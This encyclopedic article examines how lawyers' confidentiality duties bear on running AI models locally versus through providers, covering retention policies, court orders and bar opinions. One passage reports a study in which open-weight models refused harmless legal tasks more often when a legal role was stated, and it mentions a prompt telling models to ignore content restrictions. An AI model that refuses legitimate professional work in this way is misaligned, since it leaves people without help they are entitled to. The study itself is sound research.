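# Professional confidentiality and the choice between local AI and provider-run AI

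## What professionals must keep secret, and where a prompt goes

Professional confidentiality is the obligation of lawyers, doctors, bankers, accountants and some other professionals not to reveal, without permission, what they learn about a client or patient. Professional bodies enforce it through discipline, clients through lawsuits, and some countries also through criminal law. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate this obligation because the strongest models need far more computing power than an office has. Most people therefore use them by sending text (the prompt) over the internet to a company (the provider) that runs the model in a data centre. The provider is often, but not always, the developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model.

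A professional who pastes a client's document into such a service has handed it to an outsider. An alternative is local deployment, or self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware that the professional's own organisation controls. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Professional bodies, regulators and AI companies disagree about whether the duty of confidentiality calls for local deployment or whether a good contract with a provider is enough.

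### Three rules, one memo

In a hypothetical case, a lawyer advises a manufacturer that wants to buy a rival. The lawyer has written a confidential memo that gives the highest price the client would pay, an opinion on the antitrust risk, and the names of four managers who would lose their jobs. The lawyer wants an AI model to summarize the memo in one page. Three bodies of rules apply to that request, and they protect different parts of the memo.

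A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers "all information relating to the representation, whatever its source", according to the commentary to Minnesota's rules for lawyers, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. It applies at all times, in and out of court. In England and Wales, the solicitors' regulator, the SRA, holds that everyone in a firm, including support staff, consultants and temporary lawyers, owes the duty to every client. An AI company's employees are not part of the firm, and only contracts protect the client's secrets from them. The duty requires reasonable efforts rather than perfect secrecy, according to the commentary to the Illinois version, which the Illinois ARDC (the state's disciplinary body for lawyers) applies to AI tools. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without more protection, and how much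 the extra protection would add to expense and trouble or reduce the quality of the work.

Privilege is a narrower protection, a rule of evidence that lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. It would protect the antitrust opinion if the rival demanded the memo in a lawsuit, but the rival could still prove the same facts by other means. Disclosing the communications to outsiders can destroy the privilege. Data-protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects individuals whether or not they are anyone's client. In the memo, it covers the information about the four managers but not the price. A company that handles personal data on another's behalf is a "processor" under the GDPR and needs a contract with prescribed terms.

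So a firm can satisfy one rule and break another. A flawless processing agreement covers the managers' names but does not settle who may see the price. If the client consents to the use of an outside AI service, that settles the duty of confidentiality, but a court might still find that privilege has been lost, and nobody has asked the managers about the use of their names. If a hacker steals the memo, a court may well keep it out of evidence while the regulator disciplines the firm for poor security. Richardson and Snyder (2022), writing about data breaches at American law firms, treat the confidentiality rule and the evidentiary privileges separately.

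All three rules came up in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British immigration case in which "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. The judges had summoned an immigration adviser over a filing that cited a non-existent precedent. Under questioning, the adviser also admitted to pasting client emails into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploading government decision letters to get summaries. The judges wrote that putting such documents into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. They added that a firm that does this should consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator. They considered "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot free of these risks.

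The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that these remarks did not determine the appeal. They are also loosely worded. Open source normally means that a program's code is public, but that does not distinguish ChatGPT from Copilot. The judges seem to have meant open to the public. Read literally, their objection would apply even to a published model running on a lawyer's own laptop with no internet connection. The finding on waiver is also hard to reconcile with the SRA's position that only the client, not the firm, can waive privilege. The barrister Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that what technically happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the ruling. What happens to it depends first on where the model runs.

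### Where the model runs

In a technical guide for lawyers, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2026) sorts the options into four types, which differ in who controls the machines, the model and the records.

| Form | Hardware | Software | Records of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own premises | The firm's, in its own office | The firm picks and runs the model | On the firm's disks |
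| Own servers in a rented data centre | The firm's servers; the facility supplies space, power, cooling and network | The firm picks and runs the model | On the firm's disks, in someone else's building |
| Own model on rented cloud machines | The cloud company's | The firm picks and runs the model; the cloud company runs the layer beneath it | On the cloud company's disks, usually in a region the firm chooses |
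| Fully vendor-run service | The vendor's | The vendor's, including updates and safety filters | With the vendor, on the terms of its contract |

When the AI runs on a machine in the office, the merger memo never leaves the building. The software may keep a history of prompts if the firm allows it, so the lawyer, any colleague with access to the machine, and its administrator could read the memo. If another team at the firm acts for a competing bidder, sharing a machine with a log that both teams can read is itself a breach. An intruder could also read the memo if the machine is online and the firm secures it badly. The CCBE nonetheless considers this the most secure option for confidentiality because no third party receives anything.

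If the firm moves the same machine to a rented data centre, an arrangement known as colocation, it still owns the server, and the operator of the building has no login. But technicians can reach the hardware, and some facilities offer "remote hands", staff who do physical work on it. The CCBE warns that someone who tampers with the machine could get at its logs. Anyone who can touch the server and knows how to break into it might therefore be able to read the memo.

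On rented cloud machines, the firm runs an open-weight model it chooses on a virtual machine, a simulated computer hosted on the cloud company's equipment. No AI vendor is involved, so nobody checks the prompts for misuse of the model or trains on them. The firm can encrypt its stored records and keep the keys, but encryption protects less while the model is running, because the memo must then be readable in the memory of a machine that belongs to someone else. Unless the firm rents hardware that shields memory from the operator, a cloud administrator with enough privileges could in principle read it. The firm can seldom inspect the provider itself, since the CCBE says that cloud companies usually show certificates instead of allowing a full audit.

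Sources differ on whether this third arrangement counts as self-hosting. The Illinois ARDC puts it in the same category as a server in the office, because the user controls the rented infrastructure. The CCBE gives it a control rating of "Med-High", below both forms in which the firm owns the machines. The "self-hosted" category in a survey may therefore include arrangements with quite different exposures.

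### What a provider can do with the memo

A vendor-run service is the easiest form to use and sometimes the only way to reach the most capable models. It is also the only form in which the firm does not control the machines, the model or the records, and a lawyer may use one without noticing. The Illinois ARDC gives the example of a PDF reader with a "Summarize" button. Clicking it sends the whole document to a model provider such as OpenAI through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another), and the provider's model returns a summary. The maker of the PDF reader may also handle the document on the way. The application's maker, not the lawyer, controls how long the provider keeps the text.

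The provider may not be the company that developed the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and in that case Microsoft is the company that may store prompts and have staff review them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that when customers use its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company is the data processor. The terms that apply to a lawyer's prompts may therefore be the cloud company's rather than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

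When the memo arrives, the provider's system splits the text into tokens (short fragments of words) and converts them into numbers, and the model predicts the summary one token at a time. The CCBE describes this processing as typically transient, with the text in working memory only as long as the computation needs it. This step alone creates no record and gives nobody at the provider an occasion to read the price. The provider's policy and the customer's contract determine what else happens to the text.

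Scanning means software checks the prompt or the answer for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to write malicious code. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores the text without any person seeing it. The merger memo would almost certainly pass, but a defence lawyer's file on an explosives charge might not. This is presumably why the CCBE tells lawyers to check a vendor's restrictions on use before relying on that vendor in criminal or human rights cases.

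Logging means the provider writes the text to disk. By default, OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties. Some features keep separate copies. For example, a file that a customer uploads for repeated use stays until the customer deletes it. While the memo is in a log, the provider's authorised staff, a successful hacker or any authority with a valid order could read it. The CCBE points out that such an order may forbid the provider to tell the customer. Location is a further complication under data-protection law. A British firm can have OpenAI store its content in the United Kingdom, but OpenAI lists that region only for storage, not processing, so the summary may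 come from a machine elsewhere.

In human review, a stranger reads the memo, usually after software flags it. The Illinois ARDC warns that human moderators may read the logs. Microsoft offers modified monitoring to customers who conclude that they have no right to let it store and review their prompts. A lawyer whose client has not agreed to outside readers is in that position.

Training means that a developer uses the text to adjust a model's parameters. The model is not supposed to keep a searchable copy, but the CCBE acknowledges that models in rare cases memorise passages, and a lawyer cannot know which parts of a prompt might reappear for someone else. Tools trained on what their users enter are called self-learning tools. Business contracts often exclude training, and OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Consumer services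 may reserve the right to train on what users enter unless they opt out. Terms can differ between versions of the same product. In October 2025, the Illinois ARDC classed the free version of ChatGPT as a public tool and the Plus and Pro subscriptions as consumer tools, and noted that other versions come under business terms.

None of these steps posts the memo on the public internet, so the Upper Tribunal's phrase "public domain" is hard to defend as a description of the technology. Its conclusion on confidentiality is easier to defend, because a single reader the client never authorised can be enough to breach the duty, even if the memo is never published.

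### Zero data retention

Many professionals look for a contract that rules out the logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's contractual promise not to keep prompts and answers after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that the company's staff cannot review the content. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to get approval for ZDR. Under ZDR, the provider should hold the text of the merger memo for only about as long as it takes to write the summary.

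Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements still let providers keep some data. Anthropic's ZDR terms cover a PDF sent inside a request but not the same PDF uploaded to the company's file store, and nothing blocks the upload. The terms also exclude the ordinary chat interfaces of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, so a firm could have a ZDR agreement while its lawyers type client matters into a chat that the agreement doesn't cover. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years, and it keeps the classifiers' results whether or not it flags the session. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

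Providers mean different things by "zero retention". The Illinois ARDC cautions that abuse monitoring logs may persist, often for 30 days, even where the model runs with zero retention. OpenAI's current version of zero retention also keeps customer content out of those logs. Complying with a privacy statute does not necessarily mean zero retention. Anthropic's arrangement for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, requires encryption, access controls and audit logs but allows the company to retain data.

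According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days for automated review, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its current terms exclude Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models from zero data retention (ZDR) unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. In August 2026, its competitor OpenAI described this kind of requirement as conflicting with many organisations' obligations.

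## The case for running AI on the professional's own machines

People who favour local deployment point out that zero-retention contracts have exceptions and that customers can seldom inspect the provider's data centre to check compliance. The CCBE argues in its technical guide that secrecy depends on who can access and copy the data, so a lawyer who controls less of the system has to rely more on a vendor's promises. It tells lawyers to check both the contract's terms and their chances of enforcing them. The largest cloud companies often refuse special terms to individual customers or even groups of customers, so a small firm's chances may be poor.

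The CCBE writes that a lawyer with a sensitive matter "may need to use a more controlled model", but it does not tell lawyers to self-host, and it accepts that a vendor-run service suits some tasks better. Its reasoning could support a stronger case for self-hosting. The reasonable-efforts test depends partly on cost and quality, and the CCBE thinks there may be a "sweet spot" where a small open-weight model does a task about as well as the leading commercial systems and costs little to run. If a model on an office computer can summarise the merger memo well enough, a lawyer who sends the memo to a vendor has taken a risk they could have avoided at little cost. This is the strongest argument for local deployment, but it covers only the tasks that small models do well. The CCBE says that without further adjustment, their performance remains significantly below that of the leading models.

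Several narrower arguments support the view, and some are much better than others.

### Nothing leaves the office

A lawyer who keeps client information on their own machines does not disclose it to an outsider. The Florida Bar's ethics opinion on generative AI, Opinion 24-1, follows this logic. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should take these precautions when using artificial intelligence*, the opinion recommends getting the client's informed consent before using a third party's AI program in a way that would disclose confidential information. The lawyer does not need that consent if no third party hosts or stores the data. The CCBE adds that a prompt is also exposed on its way to the vendor. Vendors may advertise end-to-end encryption, but the customer often cannot tell where the message is decrypted or which subcontractors log it afterwards.

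The confidentiality argument for local AI holds only if client data stays on the professional's machines, and a tool that looks internal may still send it elsewhere. In Inquiry 3 of *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024), the North Carolina State Bar concluded that a lawyer's duty to secure client data does not change when the firm runs an AI tool on its own servers. One reason, which the North Carolina Bar Association quotes, is that programs built for in-house use may be derived from a single publicly available program. A tool can therefore carry the firm's logo and still pass text to someone else's model. A crude check is to disconnect the machine from the network and see whether the tool still answers.

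The CCBE says that running a model on the premises takes technical expertise, and a small firm without it will probably hire a contractor to install and maintain the machine. The contractor will have an administrator login, so an outsider can again read the memo. But the firm knows who the contractor is and can watch them work, which it can't do with a provider's review staff.

### Orders to keep or hand over data

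A court or a statute can require a provider to keep or surrender data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, for example, the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep and set apart "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The order came in a lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers over the use of their articles to train OpenAI's models.

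OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected customers as subscribers to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that used the API without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The order also covered chats that users had deleted. If a solo lawyer with a Plus subscription had summarised a client's memo in June 2025 and then deleted the chat, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, OpenAI would have kept it indefinitely because of a copyright dispute unrelated to the client.

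The court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that its preservation order did not extend to ChatGPT Enterprise. The order also did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, because OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers and so had nothing to preserve.

OpenAI appealed, and the two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the company's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed,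 most of them apparently news sites. OpenAI said in October that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it would not turn the data over to anyone "at this time".

A separate order required OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported in November that OpenAI was complying while it appealed. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so those chats were available because of ordinary retention. The order did not affect business or API customers. Filings in the lawsuit were continuing in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

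*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, treats the preservation order as proof that a court can override every user's privacy settings at once, including those of millions of people who are not parties to the case. This is correct for lawyers on ordinary subscriptions, and it is a serious argument against using them for client work. For a firm with a ZDR agreement, the same events are evidence that the contract can work, because the logs the court ordered the provider to keep did not contain the firm's prompts. The CCBE's concern partly remains, because it also covers laws that compel a provider to retain data. Under such a law, a provider would have to keep records it had promised not to make.

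Courts can reach records kept on a firm's own machines too. If a machine stores a history of prompts, an opponent can ask for it. But the firm receives the demand itself and can object or claim privilege before anyone reads the records. A provider has less reason to contest a demand about the firm's client and may be under orders not to disclose it. The Florida Bar advises lawyers to make sure that a provider is bound by contract to tell them about any demand for client information. The CCBE reports that small and medium-sized providers may accept a duty to give notice of searches and seizures, while large ones often refuse or accept it only in part.

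In some countries, storing AI logs in a lawyer's office gives them extra protection from police searches. Police may need special approval from a court to search the office, or may have to involve a public prosecutor or a representative of the bar. The CCBE cautions that these rules may not apply to logs stored in a rented data centre, so this argument favours a machine on the premises over every other arrangement, including other kinds of self-hosting. The protection depends on national law, the CCBE describes it only for lawyers, and it does not help against hackers or civil claims. It matters most to criminal defence practices.

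### What a vendor can change

A firm vets a provider at one point in time and then relies on it for years. The CCBE points out that a provider may change its general terms or default settings without the customer's agreement. An unreliable buyer may take over the provider, or the provider may become insolvent while it holds client data.

Providers do change their terms. Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations unless they had opted in or reported the material. Mireshghallah and Li describe how, that month, Anthropic gave users of Claude Free, Pro and Max until 28 September to opt out, or it would train on their chats and coding sessions. For those who did not opt out, it extended retention from 30 days to five years. A lawyer who had picked Claude for its strict policy and missed the notice would have lost that protection. Users can also lose protection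 by rating an answer, since OpenAI may train on a whole consumer conversation after a thumbs up or down, even if the user has opted out of training.

Anthropic's September change did not apply to customers on its commercial terms. The argument is therefore strongest for solo practitioners with consumer subscriptions, who are also the least likely to buy a server. Larger firms can negotiate notice periods and deletion on termination, although such clauses offer less protection if the vendor goes bankrupt. These firms also face a more gradual version of the problem. When a provider excludes its newest models from zero retention, as Anthropic now does with Claude Fable 5.2, a firm can keep zero retention only by staying on older models.

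Running an open-weight model also lets a firm control when the model changes, whereas a vendor may replace its model at any time. That matters to a firm that has spent weeks checking how well a model extracts clauses from leases, because an update could invalidate the results. This is an argument about reliability and has little to do with secrecy. It isn't a reason to buy hardware either, because a firm has the same control when it runs an open-weight model on rented cloud machines.

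### Material that a provider's rules forbid

Criminal and human rights files contain descriptions of violence, sexual abuse and weapons, which a provider's use policy may restrict and its software may flag. If a firm runs the model itself, no provider can flag its material or suspend its account. Some open-weight licences also include use policies, but the developer cannot see the prompts.

Local models can still refuse requests, because developers train many of them to decline those that look harmful, and the firm downloads the model with that training built in. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models small enough for one graphics card: Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus, each with roughly eight billion parameters. The paper compared their responses to 1,000 harmless prompts about violence, sex, crime and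 similar subjects, with and without an opening line such as "I am a defense lawyer". Stating a legal role made Llama, Gemma and Apertus refuse more often. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite professional introduction than after a line telling them to ignore content restrictions.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of published criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in English, French and German. Llama refused 19% of them when the prompt had no introduction. When the prompt began by saying that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, Llama refused 40% overall and 69% in English. The same introduction raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but far less in the other two languages. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none.

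These results weaken the argument but do not defeat it. A defence lawyer who downloads Llama to escape a provider's content rules may find that it declines to summarise an indictment. But the lawyer can quickly drop the introduction or switch to Qwen, whereas customers of a provider cannot change its filters. The study also covers only small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Kucherenko and colleagues sensibly advise institutions to test whether a model reliably answers legitimate requests, as well as how good its answers are.

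### Security becomes the firm's own job

The main objection to running AI locally is that someone has to protect the machine. The CCBE says that on-premises operation gives the user the most control but also the most responsibility for security and uptime. For a machine with no internet connection, the CCBE considers data loss the main danger. But an offline machine is awkward to use, because lawyers want to reach it from home and connect it to the firm's document system. Each connection gives an intruder another way in.

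Providers also suffer break-ins. The CCBE cites the 2024 theft of data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake and the 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing program, through a flaw known as ToolShell. The second example counts against running software locally, though, because ToolShell affected copies of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers, while Microsoft's cloud version was not exposed. Those organisations had to install the repair themselves in time.

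Buying the hardware also does nothing to keep one client's secrets from a team in the same firm that acts for another.

### Institutions that chose local models

The clearest case is the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which hears between 7,000 and 8,000 appeals a year. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the court has used AI to check the anonymising of its judgments since 2021, and in 2025 it introduced ChatTF, an internal alternative to commercial models such as ChatGPT. Kucherenko and colleagues cite the audit but date the internal chatbot to 2021, which is when the court began using the anonymising tool.

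Brunner (2026), the court's head of IT, explains in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* that training the anonymising model took a lot of computing power. Because data protection ruled out buying that power from Google or Amazon, the court had to buy two specialised processors. The restriction is understandable, since the training material, as Brunner described it in 2025, was 115,000 decisions in two versions, one with the parties' names and one without.

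Through ChatTF, staff can use open models that run inside the court, including Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus, as well as the commercial models ChatGPT and Gemini. Under the rules described in Brunner (2025), *Künstliche Intelligenz am Bundesgericht*, staff should prefer the local models, which the screen marks in green, and may enter sensitive details into them because the data stay in the building. They may not enter personal data or confidential material into the commercial models. ChatTF helps them anonymise a prompt before sending it and restores the details in the answer.

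This compromise suits a court better than a law firm. Much of what a court must hide is who the people in a case are, and software can replace their names, though imperfectly. The court's anonymising model found about 92% of what it should have found in judgments. A lawyer must keep everything about the matter confidential, and the merger memo would still contain the highest price the client would pay even if every name were removed.

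The court also had motives other than confidentiality. Brunner argues for "intellectual sovereignty", saying that a model absorbs the values of its creators, and wants a language model built for the Swiss justice system. The court also had advantages that most professionals lack. It already developed and ran its own IT, on which it spent nearly CHF 8 million in 2024, and it has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks to share the system.

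Other public bodies lean the same way but have not gone as far. Swissinfo's *Secure AI system recommended for Swiss parliament* reports that a parliamentary security policy committee wants assistants based on an open-source model and hosted on Swiss infrastructure to guarantee confidentiality. This is a recommendation, and Swiss infrastructure might not mean parliament's own machines. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI for courts describe general-purpose tools from large technology companies as a first stage, to be followed by specialised systems and, where appropriate, deployments that give courts sovereign control over data and infrastructure.

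France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, also favours building its own tools, but its working group on AI gave reasons other than confidentiality. In its experience, in-house development makes projects more agile, brings technical staff and lawyers together, and costs much less than hiring contractors. Some institutions with in-house AI would therefore have built it even if confidentiality had not been a concern.

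## The case that a vetted outside provider is enough

American lawyers have long shared client information with outside companies such as couriers, email services and cloud storage firms. Most guidance from their professional bodies treats an AI provider as another such company, which a lawyer may use after checking its security and agreeing on suitable terms. On this view, a lawyer who has done both has no duty to run AI on their own hardware instead.

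The most influential statement of this view is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued on 29 July 2024. The opinion does not bind lawyers, as Fisher points out in *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Each state disciplines its own lawyers under its own rules, but most states base those rules on the ABA's Model Rules, and many state bars treat the opinion as a baseline.

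### Two duties in one rule

Rule 1.6 of the Model Rules contains two duties. Paragraph (a) forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or one of a short list of exceptions applies. Implied permission covers the disclosures that ordinary legal work involves, such as stating the client's facts in a court filing. Paragraph (c), which the ABA added in 2012, requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access. A leak does not break paragraph (c) if the lawyer's precautions were reasonable.

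Much of the disagreement about AI is over which paragraph of the confidentiality rule applies when a lawyer sends a client's merger memo to a provider. If sending the memo counts as revealing it, the lawyer needs the client's consent or an implied authorisation. If it is more like storing the memo in a locked cabinet that the firm rents in a warehouse, the lawyer only has to have chosen the provider carefully. Leben, a law professor and former appeals judge, argues in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that a well-chosen tool complies with the rule on either reading. Leben reasons that sharing information with a provider whose access is tightly limited by contract and law may not be disclosure, and that if it is, the client has implicitly authorised it because lawyers need suppliers to do their work.

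### When Opinion 512 requires consent

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs informed consent before entering client information into a self-learning tool. Leben reports that this requirement covers any tool whose design allows its answers to reveal the information, "directly or indirectly". A public chatbot that trains on prompts is covered because it might later show a stranger part of a memo the lawyer entered.

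The committee saw the same danger in tools that only one firm uses. Suppose the manufacturer's law firm keeps training its own assistant on whatever its lawyers enter. Six months later, a colleague who acts for a competing bidder asks the assistant what the rival company might be worth, and the answer draws on the manufacturer's highest price. The colleague may not know where the number came from and may put it in a letter to the other client. Firms commonly separate teams by restricting who can open a folder, but those restrictions don't help once a model has been trained on the folder's contents. Running the model on the firm's own hardware doesn't help either, so a firm that trains a local model on its clients' files takes a risk it would avoid by renting a model that never learns from its users.

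A standard sentence in the engagement letter, the contract a client signs to hire a lawyer, is not enough for informed consent. The Model Rules define informed consent as agreement after the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. A statement that the firm may use AI covers neither, and the client usually signs it before anyone knows which documents the case will involve. The committee expected lawyers to explain why they want to use the tool, what kinds of information would go into it and how others might use that information against the client. For the merger memo, the lawyer would have to mention the price.

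Lawyers disagree about how far this requirement reaches. Fisher summarises the opinion as recommending informed consent before lawyers use client confidences in generative AI tools, without an exception for tools that do not learn. Leben thinks professional commentary has often read the opinion too broadly, since the test depends on how a particular tool works and what its terms allow. The wording supports Leben, because the test concerns disclosure through a tool's output, which does not happen when the provider neither trains on prompts nor keeps them. But the test also does not cover disclosure to a member of the provider's staff who reviews a flagged prompt, because that does not happen through the tool's output. A lawyer whose tool passes the test still has to address that review under the rest of Rule 1.6.

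### Email, outsourcing and the cloud

The ABA committee had considered a similar question in Opinion 99-413 (1999), which allowed lawyers to use unencrypted email for ordinary client matters without asking the client. The committee knew that an email company's administrators could read messages, but thought this acceptable because federal law and company policies limited their access. It also observed that courier services reserve the right to open packages, yet nobody thinks a lawyer who sends a parcel has given up the client's privacy. For highly sensitive material, the committee told lawyers to consult the client. Leben concludes from this that a provider's ability to read material does not rule out using the provider, as long as the access is limited and incidental to the service.

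Opinion 08-451 (2008) treated outsourcing more strictly. It let lawyers send work to outside lawyers and support companies, including ones abroad, if they vetted and supervised them. But the committee held that the implied authority to share information within a firm does not extend to outsiders over whom the firm lacks effective control, so a typical outsourcing arrangement needs the client's informed consent. This complicates Leben's argument, because an AI provider resembles both an email company and an outsourcing company. As with email, software normally handles the document and staff see it only in exceptional cases. But the provider also works on the document's content, and the law firm cannot supervise the provider's staff.

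Guidance on cloud storage mostly followed the email opinion. New Hampshire's ethics committee allowed lawyers to use the cloud if they took reasonable steps to protect client information, and included cost and difficulty among the factors to consider. The Illinois State Bar Association concluded in 2016 that using an outside cloud provider is not in itself a violation if the lawyer properly supervises the provider. In Opinion 477R, on the security of electronic communications, the ABA committee accepted that some protective measures are hard to obtain or afford, and that a lawyer may need to discuss them and their cost with the client. Lawyers then moved large amounts of client data to outside servers without asking each client.

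In *Regulation of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Needham (2025), a law professor at Saint Louis University, doubts that the cloud precedent carries over. Needham points out that a storage company and its customer both want the files kept secure, but an AI company also wants to improve its models, and lawyers' prompts are useful for that. Needham thinks the temptation may be hard to resist even when the contract forbids it. However, business customers pay partly for the promise not to train on their prompts, and a provider caught breaking it could lose them. This is a stronger deterrent for large providers with many business customers than for a start-up that sells a legal assistant and may have little to lose.

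Another weakness of the email precedent is that the 1999 opinion relied partly on a federal law that limited what email companies could do with messages. The limits on AI providers come largely from their own terms, which they can change.

### What the states have added

State bars have mostly adopted this approach. Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) lists guidance from 16 states and the District of Columbia, and several other states have issued their own. None of it bans outside tools. The table shows a selection, including some 2024 documents that are stricter than the ABA's or that deal with locally run tools. A dash means that published summaries of the document do not cover that point.

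| Authority | Date | Conditions on outside tools | Client's consent | Local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Opinion 24-1 | January 2024 | Lawyer must ensure confidentiality | Recommended before a third party's tool receives confidential information | No such consent needed if no third party hosts or stores the data |
| Kentucky, E-457 | March 2024 | Provider's use and retention of client information must be secure; a written promise may be enough | – | Discusses tools whose providers promise to send nothing off-site |
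| West Virginia, 24-01 | June 2024 | – | Advised in writing, before using AI in the representation | – |
| ABA, Opinion 512 | July 2024 | Read the terms and privacy policy, or ask someone who has | Required for self-learning tools | Self-learning tools are a risk even within one firm |
| North Carolina, 2024 Opinion 1 | Late 2024 | Reasonable efforts to choose a compatible provider | – | Same duty to secure data on the firm's own servers |
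| Oregon, 2025-205 | February 2025 | Reasonable steps to become competent in the technology; secure storage | Consult the client if the representation requires it | – |
| Texas, Opinion 705 | Early 2025 | Ensure that the tool does not imperil confidential information | – | – |
| Alaska, 2025-1 | April 2025 | Understand the tool to a reasonable degree; treat research prompts with care | – | – |
| Illinois, guide to implementing AI | Late 2025 | Depend on the type of information and class of tool | Mostly notice and a chance to opt out; written consent in some sensitive cases | Most control over data, but the "heaviest operational burden" |
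| Oregon, 2026-208 | February 2026 | AI agents may handle client intake, with qualifications | – | – |
| California, revised guidance | May 2026 | No confidential information in non-secure tools | – | – |
| Alabama, 2026-01 | 2026 | Existing duties apply to firms of every size | – | – |

Much of the state guidance repeats the ABA's reasoning. Oregon's 2025 opinion added nothing new, according to NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025). Shilling and Overberg's *Ethical Use of AI* (2026) summarizes three short articles from New Hampshire's ethics committee, read with Opinion 512, as meaning that there is no AI exception to the professional rules. Washington distinguishes consumer tools from tools with contractual assurances of confidentiality, and cautions lawyers against consumer tools that cannot reasonably assure protection. The Texas committee also warned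 lawyers against unnecessarily avoiding technology that could save their clients time and money.

NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) highlights the opinion's warning that a legal research prompt can itself raise confidentiality issues, because AI tools often learn from what users enter. A lawyer who never uploads the merger memo might still ask whether a maker of a certain industrial pump could lawfully buy its largest competitor. In a small industry, that question identifies the client and its plan.

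West Virginia goes furthest on consent. Its disciplinary board advises lawyers to consult clients and get their written consent before using AI. The advice covers any use of AI, so a lawyer there would have reason to ask even when the model runs on an office computer. By contrast, Florida's exemption for data kept in-house gives local deployment a small procedural advantage.

Guidance from 2026 increasingly deals with agents, AI systems that carry out several steps without a person directing each one. Oregon's February opinion concerns agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's website, and NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports its conclusion as "Yes, qualified." Such an agent collects confidential information before a lawyer can decide whether it is too sensitive for the tool. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative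 AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) reports that California revised its guidance in May to cover agents and that the state bar has also proposed rule changes. Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct issued a guide for both judges and lawyers, which Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Ohio's new ethics guide* (2026) praised for entering a debate that many states had avoided.

State bars have said little about cost. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) applies equally to solo practitioners and large firms but acknowledges that their resources and risks may differ. Leben's main complaint is about that difference. A large firm can have its security staff and lawyers negotiate audit rights and shorter data retention, but a solo lawyer gets the published terms and whatever settings the product offers. Opinion 512 omits cost from its list of factors for judging precautions, although the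 commentary to Rule 1.6 includes it. According to Leben, no formal ethics opinion appears to have applied the cost factor to the choice between consumer and enterprise subscriptions.

Leben thinks that a solo lawyer can protect confidentiality well enough without the most expensive product. In one example, a lawyer must summarise thousands of pages of medical records for a personal-injury case before a deadline. The lawyer uploads only the necessary records to a separate workspace, has the tool replace names in the summaries, moves only the summaries to the main workspace and then deletes the rest. Leben argues that if every security improvement became compulsory as soon as a vendor offered it, the minimum standard would rise with each new price tier.

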